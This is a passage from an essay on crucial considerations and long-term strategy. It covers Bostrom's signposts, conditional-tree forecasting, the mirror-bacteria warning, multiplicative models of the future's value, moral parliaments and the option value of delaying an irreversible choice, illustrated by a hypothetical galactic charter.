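4. Reject it. Those states are hurrying because the charter is permanent and they expect it to shut them out. If the body drops the permanent vote and offers a temporary ban on departures, most of them will wait.

The fourth argument depends on a claim about why other states are hurrying, which diplomats can investigate before anyone votes. The ladder doesn't settle the matter, but it is useful because it turned the members' general unease about voting too soon into a question they can put to particular governments.

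They could easily add a fifth rung. The officials who enforce a temporary ban might come to like the power it gives them and never lift the ban, in which case a flawed charter might have been the better choice. Bostrom presented a similar ladder about whether to vote in a national election, in which the verdict changed nine times in ten steps. He saw no reason to think it would end there, and said he stopped only because he had run out of steam.

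### Signposts

Bostrom's signposts are meant to help people who can't reach the end of a ladder tell better from worse. They are quantities that are easy to recognise from a distance and fairly certain to be good or bad. These two properties tend to conflict, so a good signpost compromises between them. A utilitarian can safely aim to maximise expected value, but that aim doesn't help with any particular decision. It is easy to count the people in a room and think of ways to attract more, but it may be very hard to say whether more people would be better.

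Bostrom suggested asking first whether more of something would be good, even if nobody yet knows how to influence it. His list, which he called very tentative, favoured faster progress on controlling AI, biologically enhancing human thinking and international peace, and slower progress in AI itself, nanotechnology and computer hardware. He included hardware because he thought faster computers would probably bring AI sooner and allow people with less understanding to build it. However, he acknowledged that someone who expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity soon might prefer to gamble on developing AI first.

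On the slides, Bostrom put only a question mark beside economic growth and beside preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes. A small catastrophe might lead people to set up safeguards against a larger one, so preventing it isn't obviously good.

For the charter, "wise government among the stars" would be good almost by definition, but nobody can measure it from here. The number of stars settled is easier to measure, but a higher number isn't necessarily good. A reasonable compromise might be the number of the charter's clauses that a later assembly could amend. Members can count these, and more is usually better while they are still learning, though an amendable ban on slavery is worse than a permanent one.

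### Red teams, premortems and conditional trees

Organisations already use several methods for finding problems early. A red team is a group whose job is to attack a plan. If it doesn't report to the planners, it is good at finding weaknesses they have a reason to overlook. In a premortem, the planners imagine that the plan has already failed, and each writes down why. This brings out doubts that people have kept to themselves, because everyone has to give a reason and so nobody seems disloyal.

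Both methods need to be adapted for crucial considerations. A red team that looks only for ways to defeat the charter will find missing safeguards and ambiguous clauses. In a premortem, failure usually means that the plan didn't achieve its purpose. The charter body should also imagine that the galaxy was settled exactly as planned and historians later judged the result a disaster. To explain why, its members would have to question the purpose itself.

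The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has tested a newer method called the conditional tree (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). The researchers chose the question of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 specialists and three "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of prediction.

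Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would change it substantially. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming an earlier event in the tree had happened. Most interviews traced a path of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates. The researchers offered $1,000 for a question that ended up among the most valuable. After the interviews, they turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Part of one question was whether AI systems in some country would stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

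Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen. From these estimates the researchers calculated the value of information, which is how far learning whether an event happened would move a forecast on average. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 2%. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, and would raise the forecast to 3% if it happened and lower it to 1% if it didn't, the forecast moves by one percentage point either way. If an event would raise the forecast to 10% but has only a one in a thousand chance of happening, the forecast moves by less than 0.02 percentage points on average.

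The researchers compared 13 of the questions from their interviews with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. For questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For questions due later, the ratio was eleven, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

This is encouraging, although the website questions were a weak comparison. People on forecasting websites mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake, and nobody designed those questions to bear on extinction. Even the best interview question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, would remove only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty, and the best website question about 0.3%. The forecasters were also predicting very quickly how they would change their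 minds, and no one can check those predictions until the events happen or fail to happen.

The choice of interviewees may matter as much to the charter body as the scores. McCaslin and colleagues wanted people from four groups, combining long or short timelines for AI progress with high or low estimates of risk. They found their specialists through funders and personal contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk above 10%. To get more sceptics, they had to add the three superforecasters. If the charter body also recruits through its contacts, it will get more people from its own circle.

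Conditional trees are good at ranking things people can already name, but the 10% threshold excludes unlikely events, including some that would overturn the whole analysis. The method is also resource-intensive, and the researchers suggest asking fewer questions per interview. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a related approach from Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, in which people imagine several futures, then write clusters of questions whose early answers would indicate which future is coming. The charter body could use this approach to start from disasters it has imagined.

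### The warning about mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, a group of scientists warned against creating mirror-image bacteria, which some of them had wanted to do. Nearly all the large molecules of life have a "handedness". DNA twists to the right, for example, and cells build proteins from left-handed components. In a mirror-image bacterium, these molecules would have the opposite handedness. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026, MIT Technology Review) traces how these scientists came to think that such an organism could threaten life on Earth.

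The first warning came much earlier, in 1992, when chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out, after a team made the first mirror-image protein, that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. Few people took the danger seriously because the technology seemed remote. In February 2019, about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a leading candidate. The bacteria might produce long-lasting drugs or shed light on the origin of life. That year, the foundation awarded three million dollars for work to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

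John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was there. The chemists also didn't know how much progress biologists had made in building cells from scratch, and the biologists hadn't realised how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. In the search procedure's terms, each of the three fields had one fragment on its own list.

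Someone from outside the project combined them. Open Philanthropy, a foundation connected with effective altruism, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to work on biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt read about microbes, predators and immunity, and grew worried. In February 2022 he described his reasoning to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear what he had missed. Relman couldn't find a mistake either, so he took the argument to ecologists and immunologists, and each found something new in it.

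Through late 2023 and early 2024, a larger group that included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, tried to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would pose an existential threat. The immunologist Timothy Hand, who also examined the problem in 2024, wasn't worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape. Then he considered that other immune cells must first detect the invader. Their receptors are themselves handed, so the cells might not detect a mirror bacterium at all.

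The group published its warning in *Science* as *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), along with a 299-page technical report. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, they warned in the report that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. They also looked for countermeasures, such as mirror viruses that would kill the bacteria, but Glass told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that none of the authors had found one they thought could save the biosphere.

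This closely matches a crucial consideration in Bostrom's strict sense, though none of the scientists called it Deep Reflection. They still wanted better medicines and a deeper understanding of life, but they now expected one subgoal, building a mirror cell, to do vastly more harm than good. They could also give up that subgoal without losing much, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces.

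The warning has changed what funders and international bodies do. Ornes reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other philanthropies have said they will not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism, and that UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (BBC Science Focus, July 2026) reported no known group actively trying to make a mirror cell. In November, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimated that the technology was perhaps ten to thirty years away.

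Scientists still disagree about where research should stop, mainly over the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly easy. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants mirror ribosomes for making drugs and sees a large gap between them and a living organism. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning, told BBC Science Focus that the limit should lie well short of the final bad outcome, so that a small breach wouldn't put the world at risk. Other proposals would use the Biological Weapons Convention or restrict how much mirror DNA companies may sell.

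Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short mirror-image protein fragments provoked strong immune responses, and says several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to compete poorly with natural ones. He told Ornes that the threat was about number 382 on his list of dangers to humanity. Experiments on mirror molecules can test some of these claims safely, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for them. But the most direct test would be to build the organism, which is the irreversible step. A RAND strategy report, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warns that containment might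 become impossible with the first successful experiment.

This case is good evidence that a deliberate search can change the direction of a research field before a disaster, even though it isn't yet clear that the scientists are right. But more than thirty years passed between the Purdue chemists' remark and the warning in *Science*, and the delay was harmless only because a mirror cell is so difficult to build. Funding also mattered. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for part of Esvelt's work and for the conditional-tree study, and it now helps fund the organisation that assesses mirror life. People might take longer to investigate a danger that doesn't interest that foundation.

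### Considerations nobody has thought of

A search can find only what somebody thinks of. Philosophers use "unawareness" to mean never having thought of a possibility, which is different from thinking it unlikely. Most of the biologists in Virginia never considered the immune system, so they had no estimate of the risk to revise.

One of Bostrom's slides lists ten hazardous future technologies, the last four as "Unknown". Another lists areas where crucial considerations might remain undiscovered. One area is insects, which are so numerous that, if they are sentient, a policy's effect on their well-being might outweigh its effect on people. Another is the smaller processes that run inside AI systems, which might have some moral status and could exist in enormous numbers. Bostrom also suggested that people keep finding crucial considerations because they acquired some of the tools for finding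 them only recently and haven't finished using them.

If that is right, a steady rate of discovery is a reason to distrust the current verdict. Suppose the members expect an average of *m* undiscovered considerations, each of which would completely reverse the verdict, and suppose these occur independently and at random. The verdict is right only if the true number is even, because then the reversals cancel out. The chance of this is

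(1 + *e*^(−2*m*)) / 2.

If they expect half a reversal on average, the current verdict has a 68% chance of being right. This falls to 57% with one expected reversal and 51% with two. The members shouldn't take these figures literally, because many considerations shift a verdict without reversing it. But if they had found a reversal in each of the last three years, they would have little reason to be confident in their verdict in the fourth.

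The charter body could also estimate how much a search has missed by having two teams search separately. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake, marking and releasing one catch and then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose one team finds twenty considerations, the other finds fifteen, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's items, so it presumably found about half of all there are, which makes the total about thirty. Together the teams found twenty-five, so about five are missing.

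This works only if the teams search independently. If they share the same training, they will find and miss the same things, and the estimate will be too low. Two panels like the one in Virginia might have agreed almost perfectly while both overlooked the immune system. This is another reason to repeat the search with people who have different starting points.

Both the charter and the choice to wait may have problems that nobody has imagined, so ignorance alone isn't a reason for the body to delay. Bostrom's narrower advice was to avoid hasty action, particularly when it is irrevocable, and to improve civilisation's ability to deliberate wisely. He thought the second recommendation was a reasonable guess, but conceded that a further consideration could overturn even that.

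### Handing the search to AI

Arel hopes that AI will take over much of this work, an approach he calls automated macrostrategy research. Macrostrategy is the study of which broad directions would be best for the long-term future. He thinks working on considerations one at a time is dangerous because progress on one may do damage elsewhere, and AI systems could examine many together. He wants people to build the tools early and design them to improve as computing power grows, since he expects many groups to be pushing their own plans once AI is powerful enough to carry them out.

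For now this is mostly a proposal. The closest working example, which does part of the task, is a thirteen-stage pipeline described in *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026). It uses AI language models to turn research papers into yes-or-no forecasting questions with probabilities attached. The models draft questions from sections of a paper, filter them for quality and importance, remove duplicates, subject the remaining questions to an adversarial review, and combine several forecasts of each answer. McCaslin and colleagues had suggested using language models to make their method cheaper, and this pipeline does similar work without the interviews.

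Forecasting questions suit this treatment because their outcomes eventually become known and reveal which systems predict poorly. A crucial consideration about the moral standing of digital minds has no set date when anyone can check it. A language model could add dozens of plausible rungs to the charter ladder in a minute, but the members would have to judge every one. When Arel used Claude to write his essays, he found that it could express a wrong idea eloquently. More copies of the same model wouldn't provide much of a check, because they would probably share its blind spots.

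AI seems more promising for combining the fragments. By 2019, the Purdue chemists had published their warning, and there was plenty of published research on synthetic cells, mirror molecules and the immune system. Nobody in Virginia had read all of it, but a language model could. Researchers could test this by training a model only on work published before 2019, asking it what might be wrong with the leading proposals in synthetic biology, and checking whether it identifies mirror bacteria. They would also need to count how many harmless projects it flagged.

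## How to weigh considerations that interact

After a good search, the charter body might have a list of fifty considerations, and it would still have to work out what they amount to together. In his 2025 series, Arel claims that crucial considerations interact multiplicatively in expectation, so a serious error about one takes away a share of everything else that is good about the future. He thinks this loss would be much larger than the body would estimate by scoring each consideration separately and adding up the scores, since an error would then lose only that consideration's points.

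Settling space is a simple example of how considerations interact. The settlers' total well-being is their number multiplied by their average well-being, so doubling both quadruples the total. If the average is below zero, doubling the number doubles the harm, so one consideration can reverse the value of another.

Arel supposes that some considerations could change the future's value by a factor of two, ten or more. If two errors each reduce the value to a tenth, together they reduce it to a hundredth, and six such errors reduce it to a millionth. His list could include more than a hundred considerations, so he infers that getting all of them right could be worth many orders of magnitude more than getting most of them right. This is his main argument for examining them all together.

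### Forethought's product of factors

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill defend a narrower version of the claim in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They rate futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two outcomes. They call a future above 0.5 "mostly great" and one above 0.9 a "eutopia", or near-best future.

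Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, without war or environmental destruction. Most people would probably prefer this to a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill share this intuition but conclude that it is probably mistaken, because even this society could have a flaw that its inhabitants never notice and that prevents most of what they could have achieved.

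On many questions, such as how to treat digital minds, no option is safe on every reasonable moral view. If people own digital minds as they now own software, the minds might live much worse lives than they could have. If people instead give them the vote, digital minds may soon outnumber humans and run society, which would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important. Similarly, a civilisation of blissful machines with no friendships or freedom would be nearly ideal on some theories of well-being and nearly worthless on others.

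Forethought uses a toy model to show how one flaw can do so much damage. A future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of several independent dimensions, and its value is the product of the scores. The average score is one half however many dimensions there are, but each new dimension halves the expected value. With five dimensions, the expected value is about 0.03, while a future better than 99.9% of the others has a value of about 0.48. One low score can make a future's value low even when its other scores are high. For example, the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

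All of these dimensions are qualities of the future itself, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Arel's list also includes strategic, empirical and epistemic considerations, which affect whether people can identify a good future and reach it, so it may count the same loss twice. For example, if all the charter body's advisers earn their living from the ships, they may give bad advice about digital minds and about the spacing of claims. The bias matters because it causes those errors, so it shouldn't have its own factor. It also makes the errors likely to occur together, which has a large effect on the arithmetic.

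### A worked example

Neither Arel nor Forethought estimates how likely the members would be to get each factor right, so the numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose the charter's value depends on ten independent factors. The members have a 0.8 chance of getting each one right, and each error leaves a tenth of the value. On average, one factor multiplies the value by

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82.

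When factors are independent, their expected product equals the product of their expectations, so the expected value is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14% of the maximum. Most of this comes from the roughly one-in-nine chance that the members get everything right.

| Situation | Ten factors | A hundred factors |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor has a 0.8 chance of being right | 0.14 | 2 in a billion |
| One factor is certain, the rest stay at 0.8 | 0.17 | 3 in a billion |
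| Every factor has a 0.95 chance of being right | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| All are right together (0.8) or wrong together (0.2) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Comparing 0.17 with 0.63 is an unfair argument for comprehensive reflection, because improving ten factors takes much more work than improving one. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures*, the collection that includes his essay with Moorhouse, that a fixed amount of improvement does the most good when spread across the factors. The advantage is tiny in this example. Making one factor certain raises its average multiplier by 0.18 and gives an expected value of 0.168, while spreading the same 0.18 evenly across all ten gives 0.171.

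A better argument for doing everything is that the gains grow as the work proceeds. Raising the first factor from 0.8 to 0.95 adds about 0.02 to the expected value, while raising the tenth, after the other nine, adds about 0.09. If the members stop after five, they get only about 30% of the total gain. But they could still take the factors one at a time, in any order, and reach the same final value. Because the factors multiply, the members have a reason to finish the list, but they need another reason to examine all the factors together.

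The last row of the table shows that the gain from reflection depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If all ten have the same cause, the expected value is already 0.8, so reflection can add at most 0.2. The members should then look for that cause and remove it. MacAskill finds the same effect in Forethought's model, where the expected product of five factors is 1/6 if they are perfectly correlated and 1/32 if they are independent, even though each factor has the same average in both cases.

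MacAskill concludes from this that a single decision-maker could be better than many, even one who did somewhat worse on each issue, because one person has a better chance of getting everything right at once. He recognises that this goes against his own preference for spreading power widely, and he urges caution because centralised power has a terrible record. Looking only at the average also obscures the risk of losing nearly everything. In the example, correlation gives the members an 80% chance of complete success and a 20% chance of near-total loss, whereas ten independent factors would almost never all go wrong.

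### Whether one error really costs so much

How bad an error is depends partly on which moral view is correct. Forethought calls a view "fussy" if few futures count as mostly great under it, and "easygoing" if many do. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, is very fussy. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so under this view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

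Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if value has an upper limit, only a few versions of that view put a good enough society close to it. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range extra resources add value at a practically constant rate, as they do for a total utilitarian. If the limit applies to the difference humanity makes, common-sense utopia may do well. But if that version limits good and bad things separately, a civilisation around 10²² stars could lose more than half the possible value because one part in 10²² of it, a single star system, was bad.

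A view is easygoing if it subtracts the bad from the good before applying a low limit. Such a view implies that if a million galaxies of misery are exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, adding one pleasant star system makes the future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible and conclude that the correct view is probably fussy.

They reach this conclusion only for moral views that can compare any two prospects and follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and they acknowledge that some reasonable views don't. Fussy views also have strange implications, such as that a total utilitarian should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble that offers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. Someone who finds that absurd has reason to doubt that most errors would destroy nine-tenths of the value, and therefore to doubt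 the figures in the example.

### Shulman's objection

Even if value is this fragile, that may not mean people should work on the fragile factors. Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, raised this problem in an August 2025 comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's EA Forum summary of the essay. Arel describes the comment as retracted and doubts that he can do it full justice. But Shulman seems to have removed only a duplicate, and the comment is still in the thread.

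Shulman granted that if the future depends on a great many factors, it will probably fall far short of the best possible. That seems to leave a lot to gain, but people who improve some factors will still get many others wrong. They might raise the future from a ten-billionth of the best possible value to a billionth, a tenfold improvement that is still almost nothing. In a less fragile world, where people are richer, better informed and better at bargaining, things might tend to go right without anyone fixing each factor. Shulman thought it more valuable to prevent a disaster that would derail such a world, such as a permanent dictatorship that does crazy things.

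Suppose the members think there is a 90% chance that the future depends on a hundred factors, as in the table, and a 10% chance that it will go almost perfectly unless a dictator seizes power. In the first case, making the future ten times better adds about 0.000002% of the maximum value. In the second, reducing the risk of dictatorship by one percentage point adds 1%. After the members weight these gains by 90% and 10%, reducing the risk of dictatorship is about 50,000 times as valuable.

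MacAskill replied that the objection is right if there are a hundred factors but may not be if there are five. He thought the best opportunities might lie in worlds where value is the product of only a few factors. People could also focus on improving worlds where only one factor is wrong. In the ten-factor example, such a world is worth 0.1, and correcting that factor adds 0.9. Or they could improve many factors at once. Moorhouse added that preventing the kind of disaster Shulman described might do this.

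MacAskill also distinguished two reasons why a good future might be easy to reach. People might discover what is best and pursue it, in which case he agreed with Shulman. Or the correct moval view might be easy to satisfy. He argued that in this second case we can't assume that reaching 100% on an easygoing view matters more than reaching 1% on a fussy one, because the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

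Arel replies to Shulman's remark that less fragile worlds have better ways of finding out what is true. He thinks automated macrostrategy research could help create such a world by identifying a few broad measures that strengthen one another and gradually put humanity in a better position. Even without this research, he expects people to find some good proxies for progress.

This reply is reasonable, but it gives up much of the original argument. Arel used the large number of considerations to show how much comprehensive reflection could achieve. As that number grows, the possible gain increases but the chance of achieving it falls, so Shulman's objection is most damaging at the upper end of Arel's range. If a few broad measures can deal with most of the considerations, then the considerations are not independent.

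Arel took this further in a January 2026 post called *If we get primary cruxes right, secondary cruxes will be solved automatically*. He uses "crux" to mean a crucial consideration. Primary cruxes are the ones that, together, are enough to get right to ensure that people get the rest right too, so people can leave the secondary ones for later. At the highest level he names two primary cruxes, avoiding existential catastrophe and achieving deep reflection, and he says that several different sets of more specific ones might also be enough.

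On this view, the charter body should look for the shortest sufficient set. But Arel defines deep reflection partly as having worked out a strategy for all the cruxes and being likely to act on it, so deep reflection is sufficient almost by definition. The body's members would still need to know which institutions or habits produce it. One commenter doubted that sorting cruxes into primary and secondary makes them easier to identify, and asked for an example.

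### Complex cluelessness

The members might still try to improve the factors one at a time, starting with the standing of digital minds. Arel connects the risk that this could damage the other factors to a problem the philosopher Hilary Greaves described in *Cluelessness* (2016).

Every act has long-run effects that nobody can predict. Greaves argued that we can often ignore these effects when making a decision. Someone who leaves home a minute late may alter the traffic and eventually change who is born, but she has no reason to expect the effects to be better or worse than those of leaving on time. Because the two possibilities are symmetrical, these effects don't need to influence when she leaves.

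Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. It arises when people have some reason to think an act's unforeseen effects will tend to be substantially better than the alternative's, some reason to think they will tend to be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. They can't appeal to symmetry, because the reasons are specific and different in kind.

Full voting rights for digital minds could put the members in this position. Suppose the reform makes it certain that the body gets their standing right, so that factor's average multiplier rises from 0.82 to 1. But these minds can multiply quickly and may dominate every election, which affects a second factor, the quality of government. The reform does more harm than good if it reduces the chance of getting government right from 80% to less than about 64%. If the members can only narrow that chance to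 between 50% and 75%, and have no reason to prefer any number in that range, they can't say whether the reform improves the charter.

Interactions like this are a better reason to study considerations together than multiplication alone. Someone who studies only the standing of digital minds will recommend giving them the vote. If they also studied government, they might instead suggest giving each group of minds a fixed number of seats, which protects the minds without rewarding rapid copying.

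But a wider study doesn't always solve the problem. Arel believes that sufficiently sophisticated analysis can, especially with advanced AI. This is plausible when the members lack facts or can't follow a long chain of effects, but less so when they have the facts and still don't know how to compare, say, a loss of human control with a gain in the well-being of strangers. Comprehensive reflection also has long-run effects, so it faces the same difficulty.

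Bostrom suggested a more modest response in his 2014 talk. Few people care only about the total welfare of the universe. If a person can't draw stable conclusions from that concern, they should give their other values more weight until they can. The members might not know whether the charter would be good over a million years, but they can act on the knowledge that some of the engines have failed in tests and that a crew would be aboard.

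### How far to move on a new argument

Somebody will raise a new consideration while the members are still weighing the old ones. Suppose they value the charter at +100, and then a philosopher presents an argument that, taken at face value, would lower that to −200. Bostrom advised people to change their estimates by less than such an argument seems to require, because new crucial considerations keep turning up and the latest is unlikely to be the last.

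He gave no formula, but the members could start from their own record. Suppose that half the arguments of this kind have later turned out to have an answer that restored the previous estimate. The charter's expected value is then

0.5 × (−200) + 0.5 × 100 = −50.

They should now oppose the charter, though much less strongly than the philosopher does. If two-thirds of such arguments had failed, the expected value would be zero, and if more had failed, they should still support the charter.

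This only corrects for the habit of taking arguments at face value. Members who had already allowed for possible replies when they estimated −200 would be discounting the argument twice. The +100 also rests on arguments that someone may answer, so they should treat it with the same suspicion. If they discount only new arguments, they will favour whatever they believed first.

The discount should also depend on how closely people have examined the argument. The case against mirror bacteria deserved much more weight after Relman and other specialists had looked for a flaw and found none than it did when Esvelt first thought of it. A fixed discount would ignore that difference. It is also hard to calculate a failure rate in a young field, because there are few past arguments and people may dispute which of them failed.

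### Giving each moral view a voice

Some disagreements among the members will be about which moral view is correct, and better forecasts won't settle those. One method is to score each option on every view and average the scores, weighted by the probability that each view is true. This requires putting the scores on a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine which option scores highest.

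Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought use two options to show that the better choice can depend on how value is compared across moral views. The cautious option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with eutopia and extinction at 5% each. The ambitious option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They assess both on three utilitarian views, each with a probability of one third, which differ on whether value has an upper or lower limit. If they set the difference in value between the best future and extinction to be the same on all three views, the cautious option is much better and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. If they instead adjust the scores to have the same statistical spread on every view, the cautious option is only slightly better. A third method compares the views in pairs, using outcomes that seem to have the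 same value on both, and ranks the ambitious option much higher.

If the members scale every view by the best future it allows, a view can matter less because there is more at stake. This seems absurd, which makes this scale easier to reject than some others. For example, around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On this scale, that discovery would reduce the weight of unlimited views in ordinary decisions by a factor of more than a billion.

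Bostrom recommended the parliamentary model, which needs no common scale. A person who is unsure which moral theory is true imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates debate, trade and compromise, and the person does whatever they decide.

Suppose a member gives 60% probability to a view that favours growth and 40% to one that puts rights first, so the first view gets 60 delegates and the second gets 40. The delegates disagree about two clauses of the charter. The growth delegates want to open the galaxy to settlement, which they rate at 10 points, and to let people own digital minds, which they rate at 2. The rights delegates want to ban the ownership of digital minds, which they rate at 10, and to postpone settlement, which they rate at 2.

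If the delegates don't make a deal, a lottery weighted by seats will settle each clause. The growth delegates can then expect 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 points and the rights delegates 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. If they agree to allow settlement and ban ownership, each side gets 10 points. Both sides prefer this deal, and they can reach it without deciding whether a point for growth is worth the same as a point for rights.

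The result depends heavily on the lottery, though. Under ordinary majority voting, the growth delegates would win both clauses, collect all 12 points and have no reason to negotiate. Bostrom's outline doesn't specify a voting rule, what happens if talks fail, or who decides which questions go to a vote. Some theories' delegates will be bad at bargaining for reasons unrelated to whether the theories are true. If the rights delegates believe that owning a mind is always wrong, they can't offer to tolerate it in exchange for something else, while more flexible delegates can trade on every clause.

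Because seats depend only on probability, a theory on which the charter would be a catastrophe gets as many seats as an equally probable theory on which the charter hardly matters. Trading helps if the first theory's delegates have something to offer, but they may not. The members also have no agreed method for assigning the probabilities.

Bostrom thought the parliament metaphor might not be exactly right, but that it was close in many situations and unlikely to recommend anything totally crazy. Unlike in a negotiation between real groups, one person has to imagine every delegate and may let a favourite win. Two members could guard against this by separately working through a parliament with the same seats and voting rule, then comparing the deals they reach.

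## Deciding how long to delay an irreversible choice

Suppose the charter body has narrowed its options to two permanent charters. Charter A is ideal on one moral view and worthless on a rival view, and charter B is the reverse. The members think the first view is 60% likely to be true. They could sign charter A today or keep studying to try to find out which view is right. To decide, they need to know what further study is worth and what they would lose by waiting.

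### Where the value of waiting comes from

Economists worked out how to calculate the value of waiting while studying environmental damage. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can reduce its net benefit, in which case an efficient policy will generally restrict the project. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined a similar choice about whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners can build a postponed road later, but they can't regrow an old forest within their lifetimes.

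Suppose the road would be worth 6 units, and the forest is equally likely to be worth 10 units or nothing, depending on how much people come to value it. A planner who uses the forest's average value of 5 units builds the road. If she waits until she knows what the forest is worth, she keeps it if it's worth 10 and builds the road if it's worth nothing, which gives her 8 units on average. She should wait unless going without the road in the meantime would lose more than 2 units. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

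Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the general argument in two periods. If a landowner develops her land in the first period, whatever she learns afterwards is useless to her, because she has no choice left to make. If she keeps it, she can choose again in the second period. Let *K* be the later benefit of keeping the land and *D* the later benefit of developing it, both uncertain at first, and let E stand for an average over the possibilities. The option value is then

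E[max(*K*, *D*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*D*]).

The first term is the value she can expect if she chooses after learning the facts, and the second is the value she can expect if she chooses without them. For the forest, the difference is 8 − 6 = 2. The difference can never be negative, because someone who knows the facts can always make the choice she would have made without them. Fisher admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had just used the averages.

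*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning from the net value of waiting. In the example, learning is worth 2 units. If the city would lose 1.5 units to traffic jams during the delay, waiting is still better, but only by half a unit. Businesses face the same problem. According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), a firm should make an irreversible investment only when it would lose more by deferring than it expects to gain from the information.

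The argument is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices. If people can develop a little at a time, the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour caution. Fisher's version also depends on knowledge arriving whether or not anyone builds, but settlers might learn things about governing other stars that nobody could learn at home. Waiting can be irreversible too. If other states claim the best stars while the members are studying, the body can't get them back by approving a better charter later.

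### How long the charter could wait

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The right charter is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth nothing, so signing charter A now has an expected value of 60. If further study were certain to find the right charter, waiting would be worth 100 and the option value would be 40. If study picks the right charter nine times in ten, whichever view is true, waiting is worth 90 before any losses from the delay. The members could lose up to a third of that and still do at least as well as by signing today.

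How long this allows depends on how quickly they lose value. Suppose the only loss comes from a yearly risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything, and that this risk exists only while they wait, because settling other stars would end it. If *p* is the accuracy of the study and *r* is the yearly risk, the members break even after *T* years, where

*p* × (1 − *r*)^*T* = 0.6.

| Accuracy of the study | Loss the members can tolerate | Break-even delay at 0.1% a year | Break-even delay at 1% a year |
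|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | None | None | None |
| 0.65 | 8% | 80 years | 8 years |
| 0.75 | 20% | 223 years | 22 years |
| 0.90 | 33% | 405 years | 40 years |
| 1.00 | 40% | 511 years | 51 years |

At an accuracy of 0.6, waiting has no benefit, since the members would do just as well by signing charter A immediately. Raising the accuracy from 0.65 to 0.9 allows a delay about five times as long, as would cutting the yearly risk to a fifth. The case for delay therefore depends on how good the reflection is. A member who favours a long wait has to explain why the reflection would work, as well as why a mistake would be terrible.

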